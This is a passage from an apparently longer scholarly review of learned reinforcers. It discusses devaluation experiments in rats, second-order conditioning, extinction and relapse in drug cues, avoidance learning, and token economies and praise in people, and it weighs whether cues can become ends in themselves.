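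2. Light A and a new sound, X, came together before banana. Light B and another new sound, Y, also came together before banana.

Suppose each kind of pellet is worth 10. By the second stage the rat expects 10 from either light and gets 10, so according to the Rescorla-Wagner rule neither sound gains any value. The rat learns nothing new from sound X, since light A already predicted banana. But light B had predicted grape, so the rat can learn that sound Y goes with the banana flavour.

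The rats worked more for sound Y than for sound X, and about as much for Y as for light A, which had both kinds of connection with food. Only five rats took part, and the change of flavour might have given Y a little value of its own. In a 2008 follow-up, Burke and colleagues report that spoiling the food completely stopped healthy rats from working for Y. This makes it less likely that Y had value of its own, and suggests that the rats wanted it only for the banana flavour it predicted.

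The follow-up also tested rats with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex. These rats worked normally for an ordinary trained cue but not for Y. Rigoli concludes that this region represents the connection between a cue and its reward, not the cue's own value. That would explain why orbitofrontal damage can impair work for learned reinforcers without eliminating it.

The result for Y also answers a worry about the devaluation tests. The rats in the 2007 experiment got sick in their home cages, so they might have treated pellets in the test box as a different, safer food. If so, spoiling the food would not have changed what they did in the box. But at least in the follow-up, the rats used what they had learned about the food when deciding whether to work for Y.

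A learned reinforcer can therefore be a means, an end of some sort, or both. An ordinary cue still works as a reinforcer after the food is devalued because its general value is enough to keep the rat pressing. Devaluing the food should have removed one of the cue's two attractions, so the lack of any effect is a little odd. Perhaps either attraction is enough by itself, or the groups were too small to show a partial drop in pressing.

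These experiments bear on the finding in *Preconditioned cues have no value* that rats would not press a lever for a cue whose link to food they could only infer. The paper treated the lever test as a test of cached value, citing the experiment by Parkinson and colleagues. Its reviewers asked why knowing that food was coming should not also lead rats to press. The results with sound Y suggest that it can, although Y, unlike a preconditioned cue, had been directly followed by food.

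"General value" can also be read in more than one way. Burke and colleagues kept their rats at 85% of their normal weight, so they were hungry throughout the test. A hungry rat that no longer wants grape pellets may still take the cue to mean that some kind of food is coming. It would then want the cue as a means to food in general. Devaluing one flavour can't rule this out, because the rat would still want other food. A stronger test would also remove the hunger, and let the rats learn beforehand what food is worth to them when they are full.

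### The second-order cue outlasts the first

Surprisingly, animals tested with the same method can keep responding to a cue that has never accompanied food. Rigoli describes a second-order conditioning experiment, published by Robert Rescorla in 1980, in which a light came before food and a tone came before the light. Once the animals responded to both, the experimenter devalued the food, for instance by letting them eat until they were full. They stopped responding to the light but kept responding to the tone. Peter Holland and Rescorla had reported in 1975 that responding to a second-order cue survived after they devalued food in two different ways.

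The tone got its power from the light but kept it after the light lost its own. Neither of the two simplest theories predicts this. An animal that judges cues by thinking ahead would expect the tone to lead to the light and the light to spoiled food, so it would lose interest in both cues. An animal that only looks up stored values would keep responding to both, because neither cue has appeared since the food went bad.

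| | If the animal thinks ahead to the food | If the animal uses stored values | Rescorla's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to the light | Stops | Continues | Stopped |
| Response to the tone | Stops | Continues | Continued |

Rigoli's explanation is that the animals value the light partly as a means to food and partly for itself, while they value the tone only for itself. The light followed the tone when the animals learned about the tone, so they could attach the light's value to it without storing anything about the food. The pattern is similar for unpleasant events. Rats learned to fear a signal for shock, and then a second signal that predicted the first. They still reacted to the second signal after the experimenters had extinguished their reaction to the first.

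This would mean that a learned value becomes harder to revise the further it is from the original reward. But the evidence is about anticipation, and as Rigoli notes, researchers have not tested whether animals will still work for a second-order cue after the food has been devalued. The animals may also have kept responding to the tone without valuing it, because they had linked it directly with the reaction that the light used to cause, much as a person might tense up at a ringtone without liking or disliking it.

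Spoiling the food removed the response to Rescorla's light, but it did not stop the rats studied by Parkinson and colleagues from working for their visual cue. These results are compatible if different responses depend on different kinds of learning. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* (2015) reports that sign-tracking (approaching the cue) survives devaluation, but goal-tracking (waiting at the food site) does not. Waiting at the food site makes sense only if the animal wants the food. A cue may therefore no longer send a rat to the food cup but still be attractive enough to work for.

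### An end or an out-of-date estimate

Rigoli argues from these experiments that learning can create new ends, in two steps. The cue first acquires cached value through Pavlovian learning. Later, when the animal decides what to do, this cached value enters its reward function. The light is then an end in itself, like the chocolate bar in Rigoli's example, rather than a means to one, like the fridge.

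Rigoli considers the objection that a reward function cannot contain cached values by definition, and finds it too strict. Rigoli replies that for anyone to learn a reward function, some learned value must be able to enter it, and that the devaluation results are what one would expect if cached values do. This seems a fair reply to an argument from definitions, but it doesn't settle whether the light had become an end in itself for the rats or still served as an uncorrected estimate of reward.

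Getting sick at home involves no light, so in temporal-difference learning the light's stored value does not change. Suppose this value is 10 and the critic's learning rate is 0.02. Each time the light comes on during the lever test and nothing follows, the value drops by 2%. It is still about 3.6 after 50 presentations, but below 0.2 after 200.

A rat like this would press for the light through a short test, even though it values the light only because of an old prediction of food. Devaluing the food would not change how much the rat pressed, because no food arrives during the test either way. Burke and colleagues observed this pattern. The lever result is therefore explained as well by an out-of-date estimate as by the rat wanting the light for itself.

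A signal valued as an estimate of reward loses its appeal once the animal learns from long experience that no food follows, but one valued as an end should stay appealing, like the light that an engineer rewarded the artificial rat for turning on. To support Rigoli's claim, an experimenter would need to let the rats learn fully that the light now leads to nothing, or to food they dislike, and then show that they still work for the light. Two or three half-hour sessions are too few for that learning. Rigoli acknowledges that learned reinforcers stop motivating choice after enough presentations without reward, though some of their value may survive in other settings.

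The length of the original training may matter too. After a reward is devalued, animals with long training tend to keep working for it, while those with short training tend to stop. Rigoli suggests that learned reinforcers might show the same pattern, but researchers have yet to test this. The rats in the 2007 experiments had 15 to 22 days of training with the cues, so the results may not extend to cues that an animal has encountered only a few times.

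Part of the disagreement is about what "end" means. Rigoli proposes that learned reinforcers evolved as a shortcut. Working out every consequence of an action is impossible in chess and was probably no easier in hunting, so it helps to pursue something that usually leads to reward without checking each time that it will. A chess program uses the same shortcut when it scores a position by a formula instead of playing out the rest of the game. The program chooses its moves only by the score, but the score stands in for winning, and a good programmer will change the formula if positions with high scores keep losing.

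The devaluation experiments show that rats can treat a cue as an end in one sense, because when choosing, they work for it whether or not they currently want the food it predicted. Mill's miser wants money as an end in a stronger sense. For rats to want a cue that way, they would also have to keep wanting it after learning that it no longer leads to food. Neither the lever tests nor the second-order experiments examined this.

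### Cues as signposts

Some researchers doubt that cues reinforce behaviour. *Conditioned Reinforcement and Response Strength* (Shahan, 2010) explores the idea that a cue is a *signpost*. On this view, an animal works for a light because the light helps it find food, but the light does not strengthen the behaviour that produced it.

Much of the case depends on how one measures strength. Response rate is an ambiguous measure, because many things can make an animal respond faster. *Behavioural momentum theory* instead measures strength by how well responding holds up when something disrupts it, by analogy with a heavy object, which is harder to slow down than a light one. If a disruption cuts one response from 60 a minute to 30 and another from 40 to 20, the first is faster but the two are equally resistant to change. Behaviour that earns food at a higher rate usually holds up better, so food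 does strengthen behaviour by this measure.

Shahan and Podlesnik (2005), in *Rate of Conditioned Reinforcement Affects Observing Rate But Not Resistance to Change*, tested whether more frequent cues also make behavior more resistant to change. They used observing responses, like the pedal-stepping of Wyckoff's pigeons. These responses produced signals four times as often in a rich condition as in a lean one, and six times as often in a second experiment. The rate of food was the same in both conditions.

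The animals made more observing responses in the rich condition, as one would expect if the signals were reinforcers. Shahan and Podlesnik then disrupted observing by feeding the animals before the session, giving free food between conditions, or extinguishing the observing responses. Observing usually held up about equally well in the two conditions. When it differed, it tended to hold up better in the lean condition, the opposite of what one would expect if the signals strengthened observing.

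A cue's value, like its frequency, did not affect how well observing resisted disruption. *Conditioned Reinforcement Value and Resistance to Change* (Shahan and Podlesnik, 2008) describes three experiments in which pigeons' observing responses produced 15 seconds of a stimulus that accompanied periods of food. One experiment added free food at times unrelated to the stimulus. This raised the total amount of food but made the stimulus less valuable, because it now marked a smaller improvement. Across the three experiments, the pigeons usually observed more when the stimulus was more valuable, but resistance to disruption depended on the rate of food.

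Shahan and Podlesnik offer two interpretations. The stimulus may raise the rate of responding without reinforcing it, which would fit the signpost account. Or it may be a reinforcer whose value does not spread to the surroundings where the pigeon responds. In momentum theory, resistance depends on how strongly an animal connects its surroundings with reinforcement, so a test of resistance could miss a reinforcer whose value stayed with the stimulus.

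Other evidence suggests that cues and food do work alike. *Matching and Conditioned Reinforcement Rate* (Shahan, Podlesnik and Jimenez-Gomez, 2006) reports that choices depended on how often each option produced a food-related stimulus, even though the rate of food did not change. The researchers consider this consistent with theories of choice that treat learned and primary reinforcers as functionally similar, provided that the stimuli were in fact learned reinforcers. The result is harder to reconcile with delay-reduction theory, which gives the rate of stimuli no role when the rate of food stays the same.

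*Signals, resistance to change, and conditioned reinforcement in a multiple schedule* used the momentum method and reached the opposite conclusion from the signpost account. Some conditions had a signal during the delay before reward, and one did not. During the tests, the experimenters added the signal to that condition. An unfamiliar change normally weakens learned behaviour, but here the response rate rose, which fits a signal that acts as a reinforcer. A defender of the signpost account could reply that the signal still came before reward, so it was also a useful sign.

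The devaluation results are a more serious problem for the signpost account. If a cue only points a rat to a particular food, the rat should stop working for the cue once it no longer wants that food. Rats did stop working for Sound Y once they disliked the food, but they kept working for an ordinary trained cue after they had gone off the food it pointed to. The account can still explain this if the cue points a hungry rat to food in general, a possibility that also weakens Rigoli's conclusion.

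Shahan also takes seriously the suggestion that food itself may not strengthen behaviour. If it does not, then the fact that cues also fail to strengthen behaviour would not show that they are wanted only as a means, because hungry rats want food for its own sake, whatever the correct theory of how food changes what they do.

### A hated cue becomes attractive overnight

Both cached values and incentive learning imply that an animal has to experience something before it revises what a cue or an outcome is worth. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, found a case in which rats needed no such experience. They slid a metal lever into the box, accompanied by a distinctive sound, and then ran a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth through an implanted tube. A different lever and sound came before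 sugar water, and a third lever predicted nothing.

The rats learned to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. They approached and nibbled the sugar lever. After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected the rats overnight with drugs that mimic a severe lack of sodium, a condition the rats had never experienced. The next day the levers appeared without any solution.

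The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared that day, and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, even though none of them had yet experienced the salt as pleasant. Their interest in the other two levers did not increase, so the injections had not simply made them more active. When the salt arrived later that day, the rats licked their lips at it, but tasting it did not make the lever any more attractive.

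A critic that stores one number for each cue can't produce this result. The salt lever's number would have been negative after the unpleasant pairings, and it could turn positive only after the lever had led to something good. The rats must have kept some record of what the lever predicted and combined it with their bodies' new need for sodium. Neurons in the nucleus accumbens were much more active when the rats had an appetite for salt and encountered the lever than when they had the appetite alone.

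The lever became partly repellent again once the rats had recovered, even though they had not tasted the very salty solution in the meantime. This reversal is harder to interpret than the original change, because the rats had been free to drink a weaker salt solution for several days and may have learned something from that.

The experiment also only partly fits the signpost account. On that account, a sign to salt should become valuable to an animal that needs salt, and the lever did. But the salt had always gone straight into the rats' mouths whatever they did, so the lever could not guide them to it, and they chewed on the lever itself. It had acquired some of the salt's attraction, and in that sense the rats treated it as desirable in its own right. Yet this attraction depended entirely on what the lever predicted and on whether the rats needed salt. A cue can evidently be desired for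 itself without having a value independent of the outcome it predicts.

Robinson and Berridge measured approach to a cue, and did not test whether rats would learn a new response to make the salt lever appear. Sodium may also be a special case, because wild animals often run short of it and rats probably do not have to learn that salt is the remedy. That might be why these rats did not need to taste salt again before their behavior changed, whereas Balleine's full rats had to eat before they stopped pressing. Or bodily need may change a cue's incentive salience at once, while an action learned through its consequences changes only after the animal experiences those consequences again.

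### Spoiling the cue instead of the food

In the devaluation experiments so far, the experimenter spoiled the food and left the cue unchanged. This shows whether pressing depends on the food, but a rat that keeps pressing could be doing so out of habit rather than to get the cue. To find out which, the experimenter can make the cue itself unpleasant and see whether pressing falls.

Nerz and colleagues describe such an experiment, which W. David Stahlman, Cheyenne Elliott and Kenneth Leising published in 2021. Rats had learned to press a lever for a stimulus of light and sound that had come before food. Rats that then received the stimulus followed by a mild foot shock once, and did not meet the stimulus again, later pressed about as much as rats that had received the stimulus and the shock at separate times. Rats that did meet the stimulus again pressed less, whether they met it in a second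 pairing with shock or in a separate session afterwards.

Elliott's master's thesis on the same question, *Outcome Devaluation Of A Conditioned Reinforcer*, also found that rats pressed less if they had encountered the stimulus again. Elliott concludes that the hedonic shift seen with foods that cause illness also occurs with learned reinforcers. The stimulus itself seems to have become unpleasant, and the rats had to experience it as unpleasant before they pressed less for it.

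This supports Rigoli in one respect, because the rats treated the light and sound much as other rats treat food, as an outcome with its own value, which they learn by encountering it. The result is harder to reconcile with the signpost account. If the stimulus were only a sign, the rats should have learned from a single pairing that it now predicted shock. But the result also limits what we can conclude about ends, because a brief further encounter was enough to reduce the rats' interest in a stimulus they had worked for. Fear may also explain some of the reduction, since a rat that has just encountered a signal for shock may press less for anything.

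Nerz and colleagues then tried gentler changes with 24 rats. They first paired a light-and-sound stimulus with either chocolate-flavoured pellets or a weak sugar solution, which rats value less, and let the rats learn to press for the stimulus. They then presented the stimulus once before a better food, a worse food or the same food, and once more by itself. In the final test, pressing fell clearly from its earlier level in the rats whose food had got worse or stayed the same, but not clearly in those whose food had improved. The better food may have slowed the decline, but the three groups did not differ reliably in how much they pressed. One pairing with a different food may be too little to change a value that the rats had learned over many pairings.

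## How long a learned reinforcer lasts without the original reward

The devaluation tests were too short to show whether a cue keeps its value once the animal has learned that nothing follows it. In longer tests, experimenters keep presenting the cue without the reward and measure how quickly the animal loses interest.

### How quickly pressing fades

In a 1974 experiment, rats heard white noise with food 120 times and later got a lever that produced only the noise. Rats tested in a single hour-long session had stopped pressing for it by the end. Other rats, tested within a week of training, had the hour split into four 15-minute sessions and were still pressing at a high rate at the end of the fourth.

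A simple critic can't explain this difference. The rats that kept pressing heard the noise without food more often, so its value should have fallen further for them. Either the noise regained some of its power between sessions or the rats benefited from the rest. Either way, a rat that stops pressing by the end of a session may not have lost interest for good.

A cue for cocaine remained somewhat rewarding in a longer test. In *Activation of Exchange Protein Activated by cAMP in the Rat Basolateral Amygdala*, Wan, Torregrossa and colleagues (2014) let rats press a lever for cocaine for 12 days, with a ten-second light and tone accompanying each dose. For the next eight days the lever did nothing. The rats then went into a different box, where they saw and heard the cue 120 times over two days without cocaine. Two days later, in the same box, they could poke their noses into two holes, one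 of which produced the cue. They still preferred that hole, but they poked much less than rats that had been presented with the cue only three times instead of 120.

This experiment used only 11 rats, and the comparison group came from another experiment, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Slow learning would also produce the remaining effect. With a learning rate of 0.02, a critic's estimate of the cue's value would still be about 9% of the original after 120 presentations.

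### Partial reinforcement

Extinction usually takes longer after *partial reinforcement*, in which reward follows the cue only some of the time. Most of the clear evidence concerns fear. Hilton (1967), in *Partial Reinforcement of a Conditioned Emotional Response*, measured how much a signal for shock reduced rats' lever pressing. Once the shocks ended, the signal kept its effect for longer in rats that had been shocked after only some of the signals.

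This is the opposite of what the Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts. If a pellet is worth 10 and follows one light in five, the light's value settles at around 2. Once the food stops, each light removes the same fraction of that value as it would if the light were worth 10, so the partly reinforced light should always be the weaker one. A better explanation is that the rat cannot easily tell that the food has stopped. If food follows one light in five at random, ten lights in a row will bring no food about 11% of the time. A rat that has always received food after the light has good evidence of a change after the first failure.

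In the late 1950s Donald Zimmerman argued that partial reinforcement could also make learned reinforcers durable. Wike and Platt, in *Reinforcement schedules and bar pressing*, tested this with Zimmerman's method, in which pressing a bar turned on a buzzer and let the rat into a runway. Neither the schedule of the original reward (continuous or partial) nor the share of presses that worked (all or only some) made a significant difference. Leaving out the buzzer made no significant difference either, so the rats may have been pressing for the chance to run. Partial reinforcement clearly makes fear of a cue last longer, but there is much weaker evidence that it keeps animals working longer to produce a cue that was paired with reward.

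### Recovery after extinction

Mark Bouton, an American psychologist who studies how extinguished responses come back, argues that extinction leaves a cue with two meanings. The animal remembers both that food followed the cue and that the food later stopped. The surroundings help determine which memory the animal uses, and the memory of extinction depends on them more.

Extinguished responses can return in three ways. In *spontaneous recovery*, the response comes back after a delay. In *renewal*, it comes back when the animal meets the cue in a different place from the one where extinction happened. In *reinstatement*, it comes back after the experimenter presents the original outcome by itself. For example, a rat that has stopped fearing a tone may fear it again the day after receiving a few shocks without the tone. None of this could happen if extinction had erased the original learning.

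Renewal seems to depend most on where the animal first learned about the cue. In *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding* (2020), rats learned to expect alcohol or sugar after a cue. When training took place in one box and extinction in another, the response reliably returned once the rats went back to the first box. When training and extinction both took place in the same box, moving the rats to a new one did not bring the response back.

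These experiments measured anticipation, and Rigoli treats it as an open question whether learned reinforcers recover in the same ways. The cocaine experiment provides part of the answer. On the day before the nose-poke test, Wan and colleagues returned their 11 rats to the box where the rats had taken cocaine. Pressing the old lever now produced the light and tone but no drug. The rats pressed much more than they had on the last day without the cue, despite the 120 presentations of the cue in the other box. In earlier work by the same laboratory, 120 presentations in the training box had been enough to extinguish such behaviour. The cue had evidently kept its reinforcing power in the original box, though the rats may have pressed partly because the lever had earlier produced cocaine.

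| What brings the response back | Anticipation of reward or harm | Work for a learned reinforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Time (spontaneous recovery) | Well established | Suggested by the 1974 experiment with split sessions |
| A change of place (renewal) | Well established, especially on return to the original place | Found for a lever that used to deliver cocaine, but not yet for a new response |
| The original outcome by itself (reinstatement) | Well established | Open |

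Renewal is a problem for addiction treatment, because a person who has learned to ignore drug cues in a clinic may respond to them again at home. In the Society for Neuroscience's *Memory-Boosting Drug May Help Cocaine Addicts Avoid Relapse* (2010), the addiction researcher Barry Everitt comments on a rat study by Mary Torregrossa and colleagues. He thinks the results suggest that boosting glutamate, a chemical messenger, in one brain area makes extinction carry over to other places.

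Wan and colleagues tried to weaken the original memory. Recalling a memory can briefly open it to change, so they presented the cocaine cue three times and immediately injected a drug into the basolateral amygdala. The rats later pressed less for the cue in the box where they had taken cocaine, even though they had been treated in a different one. The same injection given three hours after the cue presentations had no effect. But treated rats still learned a new response for the cue, if somewhat less readily, so most of the cue's reinforcing power had probably survived.

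### A brief cue for a rare reward

Cues can sustain work for months if the reward still comes occasionally. In a *second-order schedule*, an animal gets a brief cue each time it completes a small task, but only occasionally gets the reward as well. Goldberg and Tang (1977), in *Behavior Maintained under Second-Order Schedules of Intravenous Morphine Injection*, used such a schedule with three squirrel monkeys and two rhesus monkeys. Every 30th press on a key turned on a coloured light for two seconds. The first set of 30 presses completed after an hour also brought morphine, and the session ended.

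At suitable doses, the monkeys pressed about once a second. At that rate, a monkey presses about 3,600 times in an hour and sees the light about 120 times before getting any morphine. The monkeys paused after each flash and then pressed rapidly until the next, much as animals do when food follows a fixed number of presses.

Goldberg and Tang then removed the light and the morphine in separate tests. When the light no longer followed each set of 30 presses but the morphine still came at the end, pressing fell sharply within two sessions. It recovered immediately when the light returned. When salt water replaced the morphine but the light stayed, pressing fell to very low rates within five sessions, or at most about 600 flashes. Pressing recovered within three sessions of the morphine's return.

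The light therefore contributed a great deal to the monkeys' work but could not sustain it alone for long. In the second-order schedule, the light accompanies morphine again at the end of every session, which renews whatever value it lost during the hour. The light can easily seem sufficient by itself because the monkeys keep pressing even though nearly all the flashes are not followed by morphine.

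Cues have a similar effect on rats working for cocaine. Ranaldi and Roberts raised the number of responses required for each injection daily until a rat took no more than four injections. Rats that earned cues along the way made about four times as many responses per injection as rats on an ordinary schedule. A second experiment used seven rats. After the cocaine stopped, the rats responded more with the cue than without it. As with Bugelski's clicking lever, the cue may have helped partly by keeping the situation familiar.

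The cue matters more for seeking a drug than for taking it. Damage to the basolateral amygdala slows learning on second-order schedules, and Everitt (2014) reports in *Neural and psychological mechanisms underlying compulsive drug seeking habits and drug memories* that damage to part of the nucleus accumbens does the same. Rats with either kind of damage still took cocaine normally when each press delivered a dose.

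### Addiction and the worth of the drug

Addiction seems to be a clear case of a cue that keeps its power after its outcome has lost its value. People relapse after long abstinence, often when they encounter something connected with the drug, and some seek a drug even after it has damaged their health or lost them their job. Milton and Everitt (2012), in *The Persistence of Maladaptive Memory*, point out that the risk of relapse lasts much longer than acute withdrawal, so the need to relieve withdrawal cannot fully explain it. They attribute much of the remaining risk to drug memories that cues bring back.

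A drug cue can even become more powerful during abstinence, an effect researchers call *incubation*. In temporal-difference learning, the cue's value should stay the same when the person doesn't encounter it, so incubation requires some further process.

Everitt argues that drug seeking begins as a means to the drug and gradually turns into a habit that cues trigger. In rats on a second-order schedule, blocking dopamine in one part of the upper striatum disrupted cocaine seeking early in training but not after weeks of it. Blocking dopamine in a neighbouring part disrupted it only after weeks of training. If Everitt is right, a person may look for a drug because a cue sets off the search, without wanting the cue for itself. The behaviour would then have outlasted its original purpose without gaining a new one.

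Testing whether drug seeking depends on the drug's current value is difficult because experimenters have no good way to devalue injected cocaine. Giving rats their fill of it beforehand also stimulates them, which makes any later lever pressing hard to interpret. Pairing the drug with illness from lithium chloride works poorly when the rat hasn't swallowed the drug. Rats that swallow cocaine or alcohol do learn to associate it with illness, and Everitt reports that their drug seeking becomes insensitive to this devaluation sooner than food seeking does. This is the best evidence that rats can keep seeking a drug after it has lost its value, although the rats in these tests may be acting from habit.

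Most people who relapse, however, are returning to a drug that still works. It may produce a high or relieve distress, including withdrawal symptoms brought on by the cues. Relapse also pairs the cue with the drug again. A cue may make a person want the drug more than its pleasure would justify, but this does not show that the cue would keep its power if the drug permanently stopped working. Judging by the monkeys that received salt water, the cue would probably lose most of its power.

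### Avoiding a harm that never comes

Motives to avoid harm can be more persistent. A monkey that has learned to press a button to avoid a bitter drink may keep pressing even if it never tastes the drink again. This puzzled researchers, as Gross (2006) explains in *Avoiding Punishment Is Its Own Reward*, because behaviour should fade without reinforcement, and nothing seems to happen after a successful press.

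Part of the answer is that the monkey never finds out whether the danger has passed. If the experimenter disconnected the drink it presses to avoid, each press would still be followed by no drink. An animal pressing for a food cue, by contrast, can learn from every press that no food is coming.

The other part is that safety may be rewarding. Suppose a warning light has a value of −10, safety has a value of zero, and the critic's learning rate is 0.2. The first press that brings safety produces an error of 0 − (−10) = 10, which strengthens pressing and raises the light's value to −8. The next two presses produce errors of 8 and 6.4. The errors keep shrinking towards zero but never become negative, so pressing levels off but doesn't weaken. By contrast, the error is negative each time a food cue is followed by nothing.

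In 2006, Hackjin Kim, Shinsuke Shimojo and John O'Doherty looked for signs of this reward in the human brain. As Gross describes the experiment, 16 people lay in a scanner and chose between two abstract images, then learned the result four seconds later. They could win a dollar in some trials and lose one in others. The medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region that responds to monetary reward, became more active both when people won a dollar and when they avoided losing one. Its activity fell when they lost.

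Kim and colleagues concluded that the brain treats avoiding a bad outcome as a reward. The result fits the error calculation above, since keeping a dollar is better than expected for someone who might have lost it. But the participants still lost money on some trials, so the threat was real throughout. The experiment helps explain what reinforces avoidance while a danger exists, but it did not test how long that reinforcement lasts after the danger is gone.

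Persistent avoidance is also weak evidence that the monkey has come to value safety for itself. It may press the button only because it still expects the bitter drink if it doesn't. To find out, an experimenter would have to disable the button, let the monkey learn that the drink no longer comes, and then see whether it still pressed when the button worked again.

### What would show real independence

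A motive that seems to have outlived its source may have one of three other explanations:

- The motive is still fading, but slowly. Partial reinforcement can prolong this, and a change of place or a long break can make the motive seem as strong as ever.
- The old reward still comes now and then. One delivery of morphine at the end of each session kept monkeys working for a light that otherwise brought nothing.
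- A new reward has taken over. The rats in Wike and Platt's experiment may have liked running, and someone who no longer needs to avoid a danger may still enjoy the relief of feeling safe. Allport's examples of lasting adult motives are open to the same objection.

Ruling out slow fading takes more than showing that the animal no longer expects the reward. *Learned Overeating*, a 2018 review of research on food cues in people, reports that a trained cue often still arouses more desire to eat than a comparison cue at the end of extinction, even when experimenters have told people that no food will follow. Desire can therefore fade more slowly than expectation. (It is also a desire for the food, which is as tasty as ever, and not for the cue.)

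The experimenter would have to continue the test until the rats' work for the light stopped declining. If they then kept working at the same rate through many hundreds more presentations, slow learning could not explain it. The experimenter would also have to keep the light and the food apart throughout, so that nothing renewed the connection, and make the food unappealing, so that the rats had no reason to look for it.

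To control for new rewards, a comparison group of rats would be equally familiar with the light and get it from the same lever, but would never have had it paired with food. If they worked as hard as the trained rats, the light's present appeal would explain the pressing. If, after all these precautions, the trained rats kept working harder than the comparison rats with no further decline, the only explanation left would be real independence from the original reward.

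Goldberg and Tang's monkeys would fail this test, because they nearly stopped pressing within five sessions of losing the morphine. Wan and colleagues' rats still worked for their cue after 120 presentations, but they took the nose-poke test only once, so we don't know whether their interest would have levelled off or disappeared.

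## Tokens, praise and goals as learned reinforcers in people

Money, praise and school grades are the usual examples of learned reinforcers in people, but researchers have rarely tested them the way they test learned reinforcers in rats and monkeys. Experimenters can't take away everything that money buys, and people in experiments usually want to do the task properly or please the experimenter, so they have a reason to work besides the reinforcer. Tokens are easier to study because the experimenter decides what they buy.

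### Tokens

In the 1930s John Wolfe at Yale trained six young chimpanzees to use a slot machine that delivered one grape for each poker chip, according to Natural History's *Pick from the Past*. Chips that the chimpanzees could exchange were about as effective a reward as food. Some writers thought the chips had become symbols for the animals. In *Cumulative Record*, excerpted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, Skinner recalled training a rat to do much the same thing, to show that ordinary conditioning could explain the behavior.

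Wolfe also tested whether a chip's value depended on what the chimpanzee needed. *Generalized conditioned reinforcement with pigeons in a token economy* (DeFulio, Yankelevitz and colleagues, 2014) describes the experiment. Yellow chips could be exchanged for water and black chips for peanuts. The chimpanzees went 16 hours without food or 16 hours without water before choosing, and Wolfe switched between withholding food and withholding water every two days. All three animals generally chose the chips they could exchange for what they lacked.

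These chimpanzees treated the chips at least partly as a means to reward. This need not conflict with the devaluation experiments, in which rats kept working for a cue after its food had been spoiled. Wolfe's animals chose between two chips that had both been paired with reward, so any value the chips had of their own would have cancelled out. The rats chose between a food cue and a control cue, so any such value could affect their choice.

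A *token economy* applies the same idea to people. Staff choose which behaviour earns tokens, what the tokens buy, and when people can exchange them. Teodoro Ayllon and Nathan Azrin started the first one to be called a token economy in 1961, in a psychiatric hospital in Illinois. According to Hackenberg's *Token reinforcement* (2018), adult patients earned tokens for job-related tasks and for looking after themselves. Three times a day they could exchange the tokens for things like cigarettes, snacks and passes to leave the hospital.

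When token programmes ended, some patients kept their new habits and others lost them. Neither outcome shows whether the patients had come to want the tokens for themselves, because the tokens and the things they could buy were withdrawn together. To find out, staff would have to keep handing out tokens after patients could no longer exchange them for anything. A new source of reward may also have sustained the habits that lasted. Staff usually praise patients as they hand over tokens, hoping that praise alone will eventually be enough to maintain the habits.

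Teachers use token economies too. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026) reports that they have large average effects in classrooms, but that an evaluation found the studies' methods too weak to call the approach a best practice. Only 18 of 96 published studies described every main part of the procedure well enough for others to repeat it.

Tokens do not reinforce everyone's behaviour, even when they can be exchanged for primary reinforcers. In Heer (2018), *Assessing the reinforcing value of and preference for token reinforcement systems*, such tokens reinforced behaviour in only three of six participants. A successful programme is therefore weak evidence that the token has become a learned reinforcer for any particular person in it.

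### Money and Skinner's generalised reinforcers

Most laboratory cues predict one reward, but money can buy many. Skinner called a signal that has been paired with many different rewards a *generalised reinforcer*, and his examples included money and praise. He expected such signals to be stronger and more durable than others. A token for food should lose its appeal when the animal is full, but a token that can be exchanged for food, water or warmth should nearly always be worth having, because the animal will usually need at least one of them.

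Skinner's argument explains why people rarely tire of money, without assuming that they want it for itself. Somebody who valued money only for what it buys would still want it nearly all the time, because they nearly always want something it can buy. The argument doesn't fully explain Mill's miser, who wants to have money and not to spend it.

There is only modest evidence that generalised reinforcers are special. DeFulio and colleagues note that the few early experiments found weak and short-lived effects, perhaps because they used brief signals that ended before the reward came. The team therefore gave six pigeons small lights as tokens, which stayed on until the bird exchanged them. A red light bought water, a green light bought grain, and a white light bought either. A pigeon earned lights by pecking one key and could peck another to start exchanging them.

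When the pigeons were short of water and all three kinds of token required the same number of pecks, they earned more white tokens than red or green ones. The researchers then changed the number of pecks required for each kind. The pigeons generally earned fewer tokens of a kind when it required more pecks, and they substituted white tokens for the single-purpose red and green ones, and vice versa.

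This is good evidence that pigeons prefer a more useful token. It doesn't show that variety gave the white light any value beyond what it could be traded for, since a white token could be traded for everything a red one could, and also for grain. A better test would stop all exchange and see whether the pigeons kept working longer for white lights than for red ones.

Rigoli has proposed that variety of settings matters more than variety of rewards. On this view, money would become more valuable to someone who has used it in the markets of several towns than to someone who has used it in only one, even if both bought the same goods. Researchers have yet to test this systematically.

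Results from pigeons may also be a poor guide to people. In the experiment by Shahan, Podlesnik and Jimenez-Gomez, pigeons divided their pecks according to how often each option produced a signal for food. Morris, Vollmer and Dallery (2023), in *An evaluation of methods for studying the effects of conditioned reinforcement*, tried a similar task with people. They seldom worked for the signals and showed no preference between the options. After the researchers made several changes, including a cost for responding, people's choices followed the signals more closely, though still much less closely than the pigeons' had. One possible reason is that people noticed the signals did not increase their earnings.

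### Whether approval is innate or learned

Praise could work because people are born wanting approval, or because approval has accompanied food, comfort and help since infancy. Rigoli considers social motives innate. In every culture researchers have studied, very young children help others without being asked and seek closeness, shared attention and joint activity with adults.

This evidence shows that social motives appear early and across cultures, but it doesn't rule out that they are learned. Adults everywhere feed, warm and comfort infants, so by the time a child is old enough to help, faces and friendly voices have accompanied relief from hunger and distress thousands of times. Nobody could ethically raise a child without this experience to see whether approval still mattered.

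Experiments on praise in toddlers have the same limitation. In part of *Effects of praise from a social robot on task persistence* (2026), a person praised children aged 18 to 24 months every ten seconds while they handled a disc. An experiment like this can show whether praise keeps children of that age at a task, but not how praise came to have that effect.

It is more plausible that praise is rewarding for both innate and learned reasons than for either alone. A wish for closeness may be innate, but no child is born understanding "well done", so the words must get their effect through learning. A 2008 study by R. Douglas Greer and colleagues, cited by Rigoli, supports the role of learning, since praise became a reinforcer for preschool and school-age children through observation.

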